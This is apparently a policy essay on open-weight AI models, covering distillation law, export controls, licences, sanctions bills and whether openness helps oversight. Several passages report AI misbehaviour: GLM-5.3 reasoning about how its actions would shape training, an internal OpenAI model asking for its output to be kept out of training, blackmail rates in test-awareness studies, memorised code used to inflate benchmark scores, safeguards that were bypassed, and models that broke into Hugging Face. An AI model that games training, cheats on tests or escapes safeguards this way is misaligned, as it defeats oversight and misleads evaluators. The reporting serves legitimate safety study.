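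Under the same guidelines, a model remains the same model when its original developer trains it further, however extensively. On this reading, GLM-5.3 is the same model as GLM-5.2, which shares its base, even though GLM-5.3 is much better at cyberattacks. The developer's existing duties carry over to the new version, and no one becomes a new provider.

The one-third rule keeps small users out of the law, as intended. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers who become providers as exceptional. But the rule is a poor test for dangerous changes, because removing a model's refusals takes almost no computation and distillation can add a good deal of ability with very little. DeepSeek made its 32-billion-weight student by fine-tuning a Qwen2.5 model, which Alibaba says it trained on 18 trillion tokens. Even if each of the 800,000 samples had 10,000 tokens and the student saw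 them three times, the fine-tuning would have used only about 0.1% of the original computation. The rule also compares the student with its own starting model, so the size of the teacher makes no difference. A regulator could still argue that a modification using little computation had significantly changed the systemic risk, because the threshold is only indicative, but the Commission's guidance gives modifiers little reason to expect that.

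### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier" models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. That total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement training by the developer. Developers must publish a report on each such model when they deploy it. Deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so the duty covers open-weight releases. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

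Under SB 53, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 30 times what DeepSeek-V3 took. The count includes the original training, so a modified copy of a frontier model may itself be a frontier model. But the law's duties apply only to a developer that has used, or intends to use, that much computing power itself. The hospital could therefore fine-tune the largest open-weight model in the world without taking on any duties under SB 53. The law does not mention distillation, so a distiller is covered only if its own training passes the same threshold.

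An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required a model's original developer to take reasonable care that modified versions did not create an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. If someone else spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning the model, that responsibility would have passed to them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53 left out these rules, so duties do not pass to those who modify a model, and the original developer has no general obligation to police what others make from its weights.

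New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 expressly covered distillation. It counted a student of a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing for the student cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing changes that brought it closer to California's law, so the 2025 wording may not match the rules that bind distillers from January. The clause would in any case have missed most of the students described earlier, because the computing for them cost far less than $5 million.

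### Export controls on published weights

Export controls work best on transfers where the sender and recipient are known. The government can refuse a licence for a shipment of chips and check where the chips went. A developer that uploads weights to a public site is not sending them to a particular recipient, and the people who download them can pass on copies without asking.

American export controls generally exclude technology and software already published for anyone to obtain. In January 2025 the Biden administration added a licence requirement for the weights of closed models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains, but the rule excluded open-weight models, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. The Trump administration announced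 in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

The government has since shown that it has much more control over closed models. In June 2026, it required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Whether using a model over the internet counts as an export is disputed. Just Security has argued that the export rules are also poorly suited to AI answers, because a model can produce unlimited new information for unidentified users.

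Khawam thinks export controls can still help if they are applied at the right points. The obvious points are before publication, while the developer has the only copy of the model, or earlier, when it needs chips. Controls at either point don't give the American government direct control over whether Moonshot publishes its model weights. The Commerce Department put Z.ai on its Entity List in January 2025, which means American suppliers need a licence to sell it controlled goods, but Z.ai later trained and published GLM-5.3.

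### Are weights speech?

An American law that required a licence to publish weights would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The closest precedents concern encryption software. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export it, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued because he wanted to publish his program. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999 but withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again. In 2000 a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

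It is harder to argue that weights are protected as speech than that source code is, because nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers directly. Supporters of protection can answer that researchers study weights and publish them to share results, and that the court in *Junger* protected code even though code also makes a machine do something. No court seems to have decided whether model weights are protected.

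Free-speech protection would not make regulation impossible. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against publishing it, because the order was aimed at what the program did. Under that approach, the government must have a substantial interest unrelated to the ideas expressed, and its rule must restrict no more speech than necessary. The marginal risk of a release would then matter in court as well as in the developer's decision. A ban would be difficult to defend if people could already download something equally dangerous. Courts are also especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication, so a duty to test a model and report the results would probably be easier to defend than a licensing requirement.

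Moonshot and Z.ai have no First Amendment rights when they publish from China, but Americans who want their models might have a right to receive them. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. A ban on downloading Chinese weights would raise a similar question. In 2026, some officials responded to the alleged distillation campaigns by suggesting export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

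### China's draft export controls

China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. The draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on machines abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, app or API.

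That puts the line almost where American officials drew it in January 2025, around the weights themselves, but China treats openness differently. China exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers, while new open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. The weights of Kimi K3, released in July, should therefore be free to circulate, but its developer could need a licence before first uploading the next model.

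The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than three weeks after the draft, so the proposal has not stopped major releases. How much it restricts them later will depend on how quickly officials grant the simplified licences and whether they refuse any.

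### What licences and terms allow

The original developer's licence can set terms for derivative models where the law has few rules about them. Licences differ most on whether they allow someone to train another model on the original model's outputs.

| Terms | Training another model on the answers | What follows the new model |
|---|---|---|
| MIT or Apache 2.0 (DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.2, Qwen, gpt-oss) | Permitted | Copies and modified versions of the weights must keep the licence notices |
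| Llama 4 | Permitted on conditions | Its name must begin with "Llama" if the developer distributes it |
| Gemma 3 | Permitted on conditions | Google's restrictions on use also apply to a student trained to perform like Gemma |
| Llama 2 | Forbidden, except to improve Llama models | Not applicable |
| Claude, GPT and Gemini services | Forbidden for competing models | Not applicable |

Gemma 3's terms are the clearest attempt to extend a developer's duties to distilled models. They count a model as a derivative if it is trained on Gemma's answers so that it behaves like Gemma, and its developer must therefore pass on Google's list of forbidden uses. DeepSeek imposes no such duty on developers who distil DeepSeek-R1.

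A 2025 version of Nvidia's Open Model License ends a user's rights if they disable a model's guardrails without replacing them with suitable ones. This gives Nvidia a reason to ask a platform to take down a copy modified in this way.

Even visible breaches may have no consequences. DeepSeek distilled R1 into two of Meta's Llama models and named the results "DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama", although Meta's licence for the larger Llama model required the new name to begin with "Llama". No public dispute seems to have followed.

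The closed providers' terms vary more than the last row suggests. Each provider bans the use of its service to develop competing models, but what counts as competing is open to some dispute. A hospital that uses Claude's answers to train a small model to sort letters is hardly competing with Anthropic, but a start-up that sells a medical assistant might be.

### Contract, copyright and trade secrets

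If Anthropic sued a company for distilling Claude, breach of contract would be the most natural claim, because Anthropic's terms explicitly forbid using Claude to build competing models. But a contract binds only those who accept it, and a developer who trains on Claude conversations that strangers posted online may never have done so. Anthropic would also have to show how much it lost, which is difficult when nobody knows how much Claude's answers improved the student model. It would then have to collect the money from a company whose assets may be in China.

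An American court might even refuse to enforce the term. Federal copyright law can override contract claims that would create something like a private copyright. In 2024 a California court rejected claims by X, formerly Twitter, partly for this reason. X had sued Bright Data, a data company that had copied public posts. The outcome could well be different for Anthropic, because Claude's answers are not public posts and a promise not to build a rival differs from a ban on copying.

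Copyright seems to offer developers weak protection against distillation. A federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that an American copyright needs a human author, so a model's unedited answers probably aren't copyrighted. Anthropic and OpenAI also assign any rights they hold in their models' answers to the customer. A student model trained on a teacher model's answers also contains none of the teacher's weights.

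If the answers did have copyright, the distiller could argue fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without consent. In June 2025 a judge accepted that argument from Anthropic for training on books it had bought, but not for keeping pirated copies. In February 2025, in a case closer to distillation, a Delaware court rejected a fair use defence from Ross Intelligence, a legal research company that had copied Thomson Reuters' human-written editorial notes to build a competing product.

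It is also uncertain whether copyright protects model weights, because an automatic process produces them. Open-weight licences are mostly written as copyright licences. If copyright does not protect the weights, a developer may have to enforce the licence as a contract, which would be hard to do against someone who got the file from a third party.

Trade secret law fits best where the distiller used deception. American law protects valuable information whose owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, but lets people work out a product's secrets by studying it. A provider can't easily call an answer secret after selling it to a customer, but it has a better argument about hidden reasoning, especially if someone bypassed a control to obtain it. It could also point to *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), in which an appeals court held that using a program to collect insurance quotes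 in bulk could be misappropriation even though anyone could look up a single quote. The defendant in that case resembles a distiller that collects millions of answers through false accounts, but not one that pays under its own name and asks ordinary questions.

### NSTM-4 and the sanctions bills

The White House's main policy on the alleged distillation campaigns is NSTM-4, a memorandum that Michael Kratsios sent to the heads of federal departments on 23 April 2026. It states that foreign entities, principally in China, are running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes its four commitments. The government will share information about the campaigns with American AI companies, help the companies coordinate with each other, and work with them to develop best practices for defence. It will also "explore a range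 of measures to hold foreign actors accountable".

The memorandum announced no sanctions and created no new offence. It also asserts that distillation lets foreign companies "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models, according to ASIS International, a professional association for security managers. The evidence on distilled models showed that a student model can lose safeguards without anyone deliberately removing them. A presidential memorandum in June, NSPM-11, directed defence and intelligence officials to work with willing companies to protect their models from theft and copying, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

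A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, would go further. It defines a "model extraction attack" as taking a closed model's capabilities, without authorisation, to train or improve another model. Whoever queries the model must also get around access controls, use false credentials, or break terms that forbid training on its answers. Because breaking such terms is enough, a provider could turn a use of its model into a sanctionable attack by changing its terms. The bill sets no minimum size for an attack. It covers only closed models with American owners, so it does not apply to distilling open-weight models.

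The bill mainly targets China and Russia, but its definition of an "entity of concern" also includes any foreign person who carries out such an attack. This could cover a French start-up that trained a small model on Claude's answers in breach of Anthropic's terms, but not an American start-up that did the same.

Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of State would have to assess who had carried out attacks, and a public list would follow. By day 210, a committee of officials would vote on whether to add attackers to the Entity List. As drafted, the vote would cover only attacks made after the assessment is complete, which leaves at most a month of activity if officials take the full 180 days. The campaigns of 2026 would not by themselves trigger the vote, but the President could still choose to freeze the American property of those responsible for them.

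Freezing a company's property could also affect Americans who never distilled anything. Just Security points out that it would raise hard questions for American firms whose products use Chinese open-weight models, even under permissive licences. Payments to a sanctioned developer would be the clearest problem. The consequences for a firm that had only downloaded the weights for free are less clear.

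The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). Three related bills followed:

- A July bill would let companies share information about distillation and other AI security threats and coordinate their responses, according to Senator Adam Schiff's office, in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). Uncertainty about competition law has held such sharing back.
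- The BLADE Act, a Senate bill of 5 August, would authorise export controls and financial sanctions against foreign distillers, according to Senator Bill Hagerty's office, in *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026).
- The AI Cyber Defense Act, from October, would have the standards agency NIST define a distillation attack and write voluntary guidance, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. NIST would have to separate attacks from the ordinary sharing of open models.

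The government already has some of these powers. It can add companies to the Entity List without a new law. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) urged it to consider using a 2022 law against intellectual property theft. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), the government had not put any Chinese open-weight company on the Entity List over distillation as of mid-October. The new bills would mostly add a public process and pressure to act.

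The House bill had not passed by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) called for it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Just Security had reported in the spring that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. Any of these bills that is not law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

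## Does openness weaken or strengthen oversight?

Openness weakens some people's oversight of a model and strengthens others'. Publishing the weights weakens oversight by the developer, and by any government that can give the developer orders, because neither can see or stop what people do with their copies. It helps outside researchers, who can examine the model without asking permission, and organisations that want to run it on their own terms. The gains seem to outweigh the losses for most models, but the losses matter more for the few that could help someone carry out a serious attack, because nobody can reverse the release.

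The two sides therefore argue partly about different things. CSET observes that the effects of open models are often ambiguous or hard to measure. So people tend to judge openness by its benefits or risks in the area they care about most. A scientist who wants to study a model's internals and an official who wants to stop its misuse can both be right about how openness affects their own work.

### Who oversees a model

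| Overseer | What open weights add | What they take away |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Outsiders find faults it missed | Knowledge of how people use the model, and the power to correct or withdraw it |
| Outside researchers | Access to the model's internals, tests that others can repeat, no need for permission | Records of use that a single provider could have shared |
| Organisation running the model | A version that stays the same, private data, its own choice of safeguards | A provider that watches for misuse and repairs faults |
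| State | Tests of any published model, including foreign ones | A company it can order to restrict access |

The state's position is the most mixed. Twenty-two days after the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2, CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, published a 21-page report on the model without needing the company's cooperation. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the model probably the most capable open-weight one at its release, about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier, and called its safeguards and security mixed.

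But CAISI could not have had GLM-5.2 switched off, whereas the government in effect did this to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. According to Fortune (2026), the government acted after reports that someone had got past Fable's cyber safeguards, and it initially asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could offer assurances about that model's safeguards. The United States would have had little power over a closed Chinese model either, so China's government gives up the most control when Z.ai publishes weights.

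### Research that needed the weights

Openness helps oversight most when it lets people outside the developer do research they could not have done through an API. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek-R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the leading ones.

A more recent example concerns whether models behave well only because they suspect a test. Anthropic had studied this with steering vectors. A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal activity, and adding it while the model runs strengthens or weakens some tendency:

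h′ = h + αv.

Here h is the internal activity at one point in the model, v is the vector and α sets its strength. If a vector meant to suppress awareness of testing makes the model blackmail someone more often in a test scenario, that awareness may have been making blackmail less likely.

A team at AISI repeated the experiment on Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5 and added a control. It made other vectors from unrelated contrasts, such as the position of a book, and these changed the rate of blackmail just as much. The effect of test awareness is roughly the change under the real vector minus the change under a control vector, which here was about zero. Without the control, someone could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the model. This account comes from Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated summary of the team's post, so some details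 may be wrong. The experiment needed the weights because an API returns text and not internal activity, so nobody outside Anthropic can run the same check on Claude without the company's help.

Open weights also helped to correct the early work on subliminal learning. Nief and colleagues could choose the training method, which OpenAI's customers cannot do, and so discovered that the effect depended on that method.

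Tampering tests such as FAR.AI's also needed the weights, but they support openness less strongly, since they mostly measure a danger that exists because the weights are public.

### What the GLM-5.3 studies needed

In October 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions would affect future models (Højmark and Newman, 2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). The researchers noticed this while reading transcripts of ordinary tests. GLM-5.3 sometimes considered, for example, that training could reinforce a bad action and make similar ones more likely. This is worrying because a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, keep its goals and pursue them later. In Apollo's examples, though,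 GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developer wanted.

The weights probably mattered little to this discovery. Højmark and Newman read what the model wrote, and any service that showed full reasoning traces would have let them do the same. Closed providers usually hide the full trace, so an outsider had a better chance of noticing this in an open-weight model. But a closed provider could remove that advantage by showing full traces to trusted researchers.

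The weights also could not show where the reasoning came from. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that it came from reinforcement training, in which GLM-5.3 learned to reason at length about tests and rewards. Confirming this would require records of the training, and they argue that researchers need to study such tendencies throughout training as well as in the finished model.

A developer can observe how its own models behave during training. OpenAI describes an internal model that sometimes avoided behaviour that training might reinforce, and sometimes asked for a negative reward or for its output to be excluded from training. A file of final weights contains no record of such episodes. Even insiders can struggle to interpret this behaviour. Another internal model's reasoning about tests was so elaborate that, in some scenarios, OpenAI found it hard to tell whether the model thought it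 was in training.

The security company Irregular ran into a different limit when it planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it reviewed, the model had used code memorised in training, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). The memorised code gave an early clue in some runs and only supported an existing finding in others. The score therefore overstates, by an unknown amount, how well GLM-5.3 would do on unfamiliar programs. If Z.ai had published the model's training data, Irregular could have searched it and chosen programs that weren't in it.

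In separate tests, Irregular told the model not to reproduce remembered code, but it repeatedly did. Irregular had also seen closed models use remembered code, so openness did not cause the problem, though publishing only the weights did not solve it either.

### Running a model without a provider's permission

The organisations that run models have a different reason to want the weights. In July 2026, after the break-in by OpenAI's models, Hugging Face had to reconstruct the incident from more than 17,000 logged events. It could not use closed models for this, because the logs were full of real attack commands and the providers' filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead and did in hours what would usually take days, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The attacker's data, including the login details in it,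 never left Hugging Face's systems.

Others drew broader conclusions than the case supports. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, which makes its money from open models, said the incident proved that AI safety needs "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

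The company's own disclosure is more careful, saying that the case is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models and advising defenders to have a capable local model ready before an attack. Closed providers could meet part of the need by approving security teams in advance for looser filters. This would not help a small company that had never applied, and approved companies would still have to send their data to an outside provider.

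Researchers who keep a copy of an open-weight model can also check an earlier result years later by running the same test on the same weights. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model once the provider has changed or retired it.

The broadest argument for openness is about power. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that open weights are the only way an AI can truly belong to its user, and that if AI becomes central to life, this could be the difference between free farmers and serfs. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter of 24 July 2026 signed by more than 200 companies and other organisations, makes a more practical argument that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that those models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it,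 but Anthropic did not. Many of the signers sell chips, hosting or software, and would gain if good models were cheap.

Open weights reduce the power of companies that sell access to models, but do much less to spread the power to make new ones. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from a handful of companies, and everyone else depends on those companies continuing to publish them.

### What oversight loses

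Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made an early version of the opposing case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI. They accepted that openness helps with outside evaluation, speeds up useful research and spreads control. But they argued that some models likely to appear soon could carry risks extreme enough to outweigh these benefits, and that developers could often pursue the same benefits in other ways. They concluded that such models should stay closed, at least at first.

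Much of their case rested on the fact that nobody can recall published weights. Openness also makes it harder to say who is responsible for harm. An open-weight model may pass through many companies in several countries, each of which changes it a little. Casper and colleagues point out that any of them could introduce a harmful behaviour, including a backdoor (a hidden response to a secret trigger). If a hospital's software then gives dangerous advice, the fault might lie with the original developer, with whoever fine-tuned or compressed the model, or with the hospital. A closed model usually has a shorter and better documented history.

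Developers also cannot enforce their licences well. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese military projects used Meta's models although Meta's licence forbade it. Tse and colleagues note that developers also cannot make users keep the labels on AI-made text and images, which makes it harder for investigators and websites to trace fakes.

Competition adds pressure to publish quickly. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* credits a faster release cycle for much of the Chinese laboratories' success in keeping up, and describes the result as the kind of race many in the industry worry about. A laboratory that relies on speed loses more from each week of safety testing. Closed developers race each other too, but they can still fix a model they released too early.

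Openness does not clearly increase every risk. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publishing weights worsens the risk of loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction, so they left it out of their framework.

Later assessments have been less categorical than that of Seger and colleagues. According to Tse and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, holds that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk of releasing weights. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took a middle position in his reply to the industry letter. He called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good, opposed a ban, and agreed that open weights widen access and give customers more control.

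Amodei doubts two of the letter's claims that evidence could settle: that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Whether wide access favours defenders probably varies by field. Software makers can send a repair to millions of machines, so a model that finds flaws can help defence a great deal. In biology, he fears, a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case. The letter relies on the example of open-source software, which is therefore more relevant to cybersecurity than to biology.

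Amodei wants compulsory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. This is sensible, provided the tests of open-weight models cover versions with their safeguards removed. Anthropic competes with open-weight developers, but his rule would also bind Anthropic.

### Sovereignty

Governments outside the United States and China have another reason to want open weights, because they don't want to depend on foreign companies that could cut them off. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions. Fifty of the projects are building language models, and 40 of those disclose their method. Of those 40, 19 build on an existing open-weight model, 17 start from scratch and 4 do both, so 23 use open weights.

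Open weights strengthen oversight for these countries in a simple sense. A ministry can test the model on its own languages and laws, keep citizens' data at home, and continue using the model during a dispute with the country that made it. The American restrictions that cut off access to Fable 5 in June could not have removed a downloaded copy.

The independence is only partial. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns that adopting Chinese models uncritically would replace one dependency with another. Lawfare compares the models to the subsidised telecoms equipment that Chinese companies once supplied to Ethiopia. The country then needed years, and a rival Chinese supplier, to regain its bargaining position. Running free weights still takes chips, data centres and engineers, and although a country can keep a model it has downloaded, it cannot make the developer publish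 the next one.

China may become less willing to release open-weight models. By July 2026, its commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, and the options included barring public release (CNAS 2026, citing Reuters). In October, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, also from CNAS, treated the draft export controls as a possible shift away from China's long-standing support for open models. If China stopped releasing models, a government that had built its services on Qwen would keep the version it had, but that version would fall further behind every month.

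### Can one country restrict open weights alone?

The United States could do little by itself to limit the capability of open-weight models. The best model that anyone could download on 3 December was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that would still have been true if American companies had published nothing. Without the Chinese releases, the best would have been an American model that was 84 days further behind the leading closed models, on Raschka's figures.

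Both results are simplified. Some American developers train on answers from Chinese models, so their own models might have been weaker without those answers. But a country's restrictions matter most when its companies are in the lead, and Chinese companies lead in open weights.

Stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do even less to prevent misuse because, as Amodei points out, legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing models. Such a ban would mainly protect American AI companies from competition, and it would deprive defenders of tools like the one Hugging Face used. Brookings describes policies that hold back American open-weight developers as potentially the greatest single threat to the country's lead in AI. That seems overstated, since the lead rests mostly on closed models.

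Joint restrictions would work better, but they require agreement between rivals. Amodei thinks limited cooperation with China on biological weapons may be possible because both countries would suffer from an attack. China's discussions about holding back its best models make an agreement somewhat easier to imagine than it was a year ago, although China may care more about keeping its technology from rivals than about safety.

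### What a delay of some months buys

Tse and colleagues describe releases as one-directional. A developer can publish a closed model later but can't close it again after publishing it. Waiting therefore keeps both choices open, though people miss out on whatever good the model would have done in the meantime. Whether waiting also makes people safer depends on what defenders can do with the time.

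The best test so far is in cybersecurity. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general sale and gave it to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). On 25 August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which Anthropic considers similarly strong at building attacks. The defenders had 140 days before that release, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in showing that its caution was justified.

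Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it and users install the repair. A rough way to estimate the benefit is

flaws closed in time = found × share repaired × share of machines updated × share attackers would have found.

Suppose makers repaired 60% of the 10,000 flaws, half of the affected machines installed the repairs, and attackers would have found a fifth of the flaws on their own. The head start would do as much good as closing 10,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 600 flaws on every affected machine. All these numbers except the 10,000 are invented, but the formula shows why shorter delays help disproportionately less. If halving the delay halved both the number of repairs and the share of machines that installed them, the benefit would fall to a quarter, even if defenders had found just as many flaws.

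Repairs can also put users who are slow to install them in more danger, because attackers can learn from a published repair where the flaw was. Chmura expected attacks on known but unrepaired flaws to increase in the months after Mythos appeared. Hospitals that install updates late could be worse off for a while.

Z.ai's own eleven-day delay achieved much less. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that, before the release, the company said it had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. People who download the weights get only the effects of the training, which proved weak. The released model refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, though it completed only three of them. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards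 between 64% and 100% of the time.

Lambert found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October and thought this weakened the case for a ban, according to *GLM-5.3*, a Spanish-language post by the hosting company Donweb. Only six weeks had passed by then, and investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used. Repairs made since April may also have prevented some attacks.

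Delaying a model's release helps less when defenders can do little with the extra time. A few months would not be enough to develop and distribute a vaccine, so holding back a model with dangerous biological abilities for that long would mostly postpone the risk. The developer of such a model would do better to filter the dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data or keep the weights private.

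### Deeper access for selected researchers

Seger and colleagues suggested that developers could get much of the benefit of outside scrutiny by giving selected researchers more access than ordinary customers have. Under this arrangement, called structured access, researchers might study a model's internal activity, its full reasoning or earlier versions of it, while the developer keeps control of the weights.

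For some questions, supervised access to a closed company's training would be better than open weights. Apollo's questions about GLM-5.3, for example, require access to training, which Z.ai's release did not include. Apollo has announced a pilot with OpenAI that works towards such "embedded" evaluations, and has begun joint research on the subject. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common.

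The obvious weakness of structured access is that the developer decides who gets it. The developer can choose friendly researchers, limit what they publish or end the arrangement after an embarrassing result, and other scientists usually can't repeat the work. AISI's team did not need Anthropic's approval to test the steering method on GLM-5. A regulator with a legal right of access would depend less on the developer's goodwill, but students and scientists in small countries would still have no access. Structured access therefore suits questions about how the most capable models develop, but experiments that many people should be able to check are better done with open weights.

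### Paying for safer open models

Some people would rather improve open-weight models than limit them. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that if the United States withdrew from open-weight development, other countries would use Chinese models, which may be less safe. He cites an estimate that the United States has 75% of the world's computing capacity, and believes it is better placed than China to develop safeguards that survive modification. He suggests it could share these methods, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He also thinks an agreement with China would be easier to reach if both countries had leading open-weight models, because both would be giving something up.

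Hedlin makes three proposals. The government would promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards of performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. Federal agencies would prefer secure American open-weight models where they need to customise a model or run it themselves. Closed developers would consider selling the right to distil their models. Some open-weight developers say they struggle to raise money for a product they give away, and the payments are meant to address this.

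Writing the safety standard would be the hard part. No known safeguard survives determined modification, so the money might go unspent under a strict standard, while under a loose one the government would pay for models that are safe only until someone alters them. The government could start with what works best by paying for models whose pretraining data exclude dangerous biology and for outside teams to test them under tampering. No comparable method exists yet for cybersecurity.

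Safer American models would also do little to stop a determined criminal, who can download whichever model helps the most. They would do more for companies and governments that want a dependable model and don't want to remove its safeguards. To reduce misuse, the new methods would have to reach the developers of the most capable open-weight models, most of whom are in China. Hedlin's plan to share those methods is therefore at least as important to safety as his plan to fund them.
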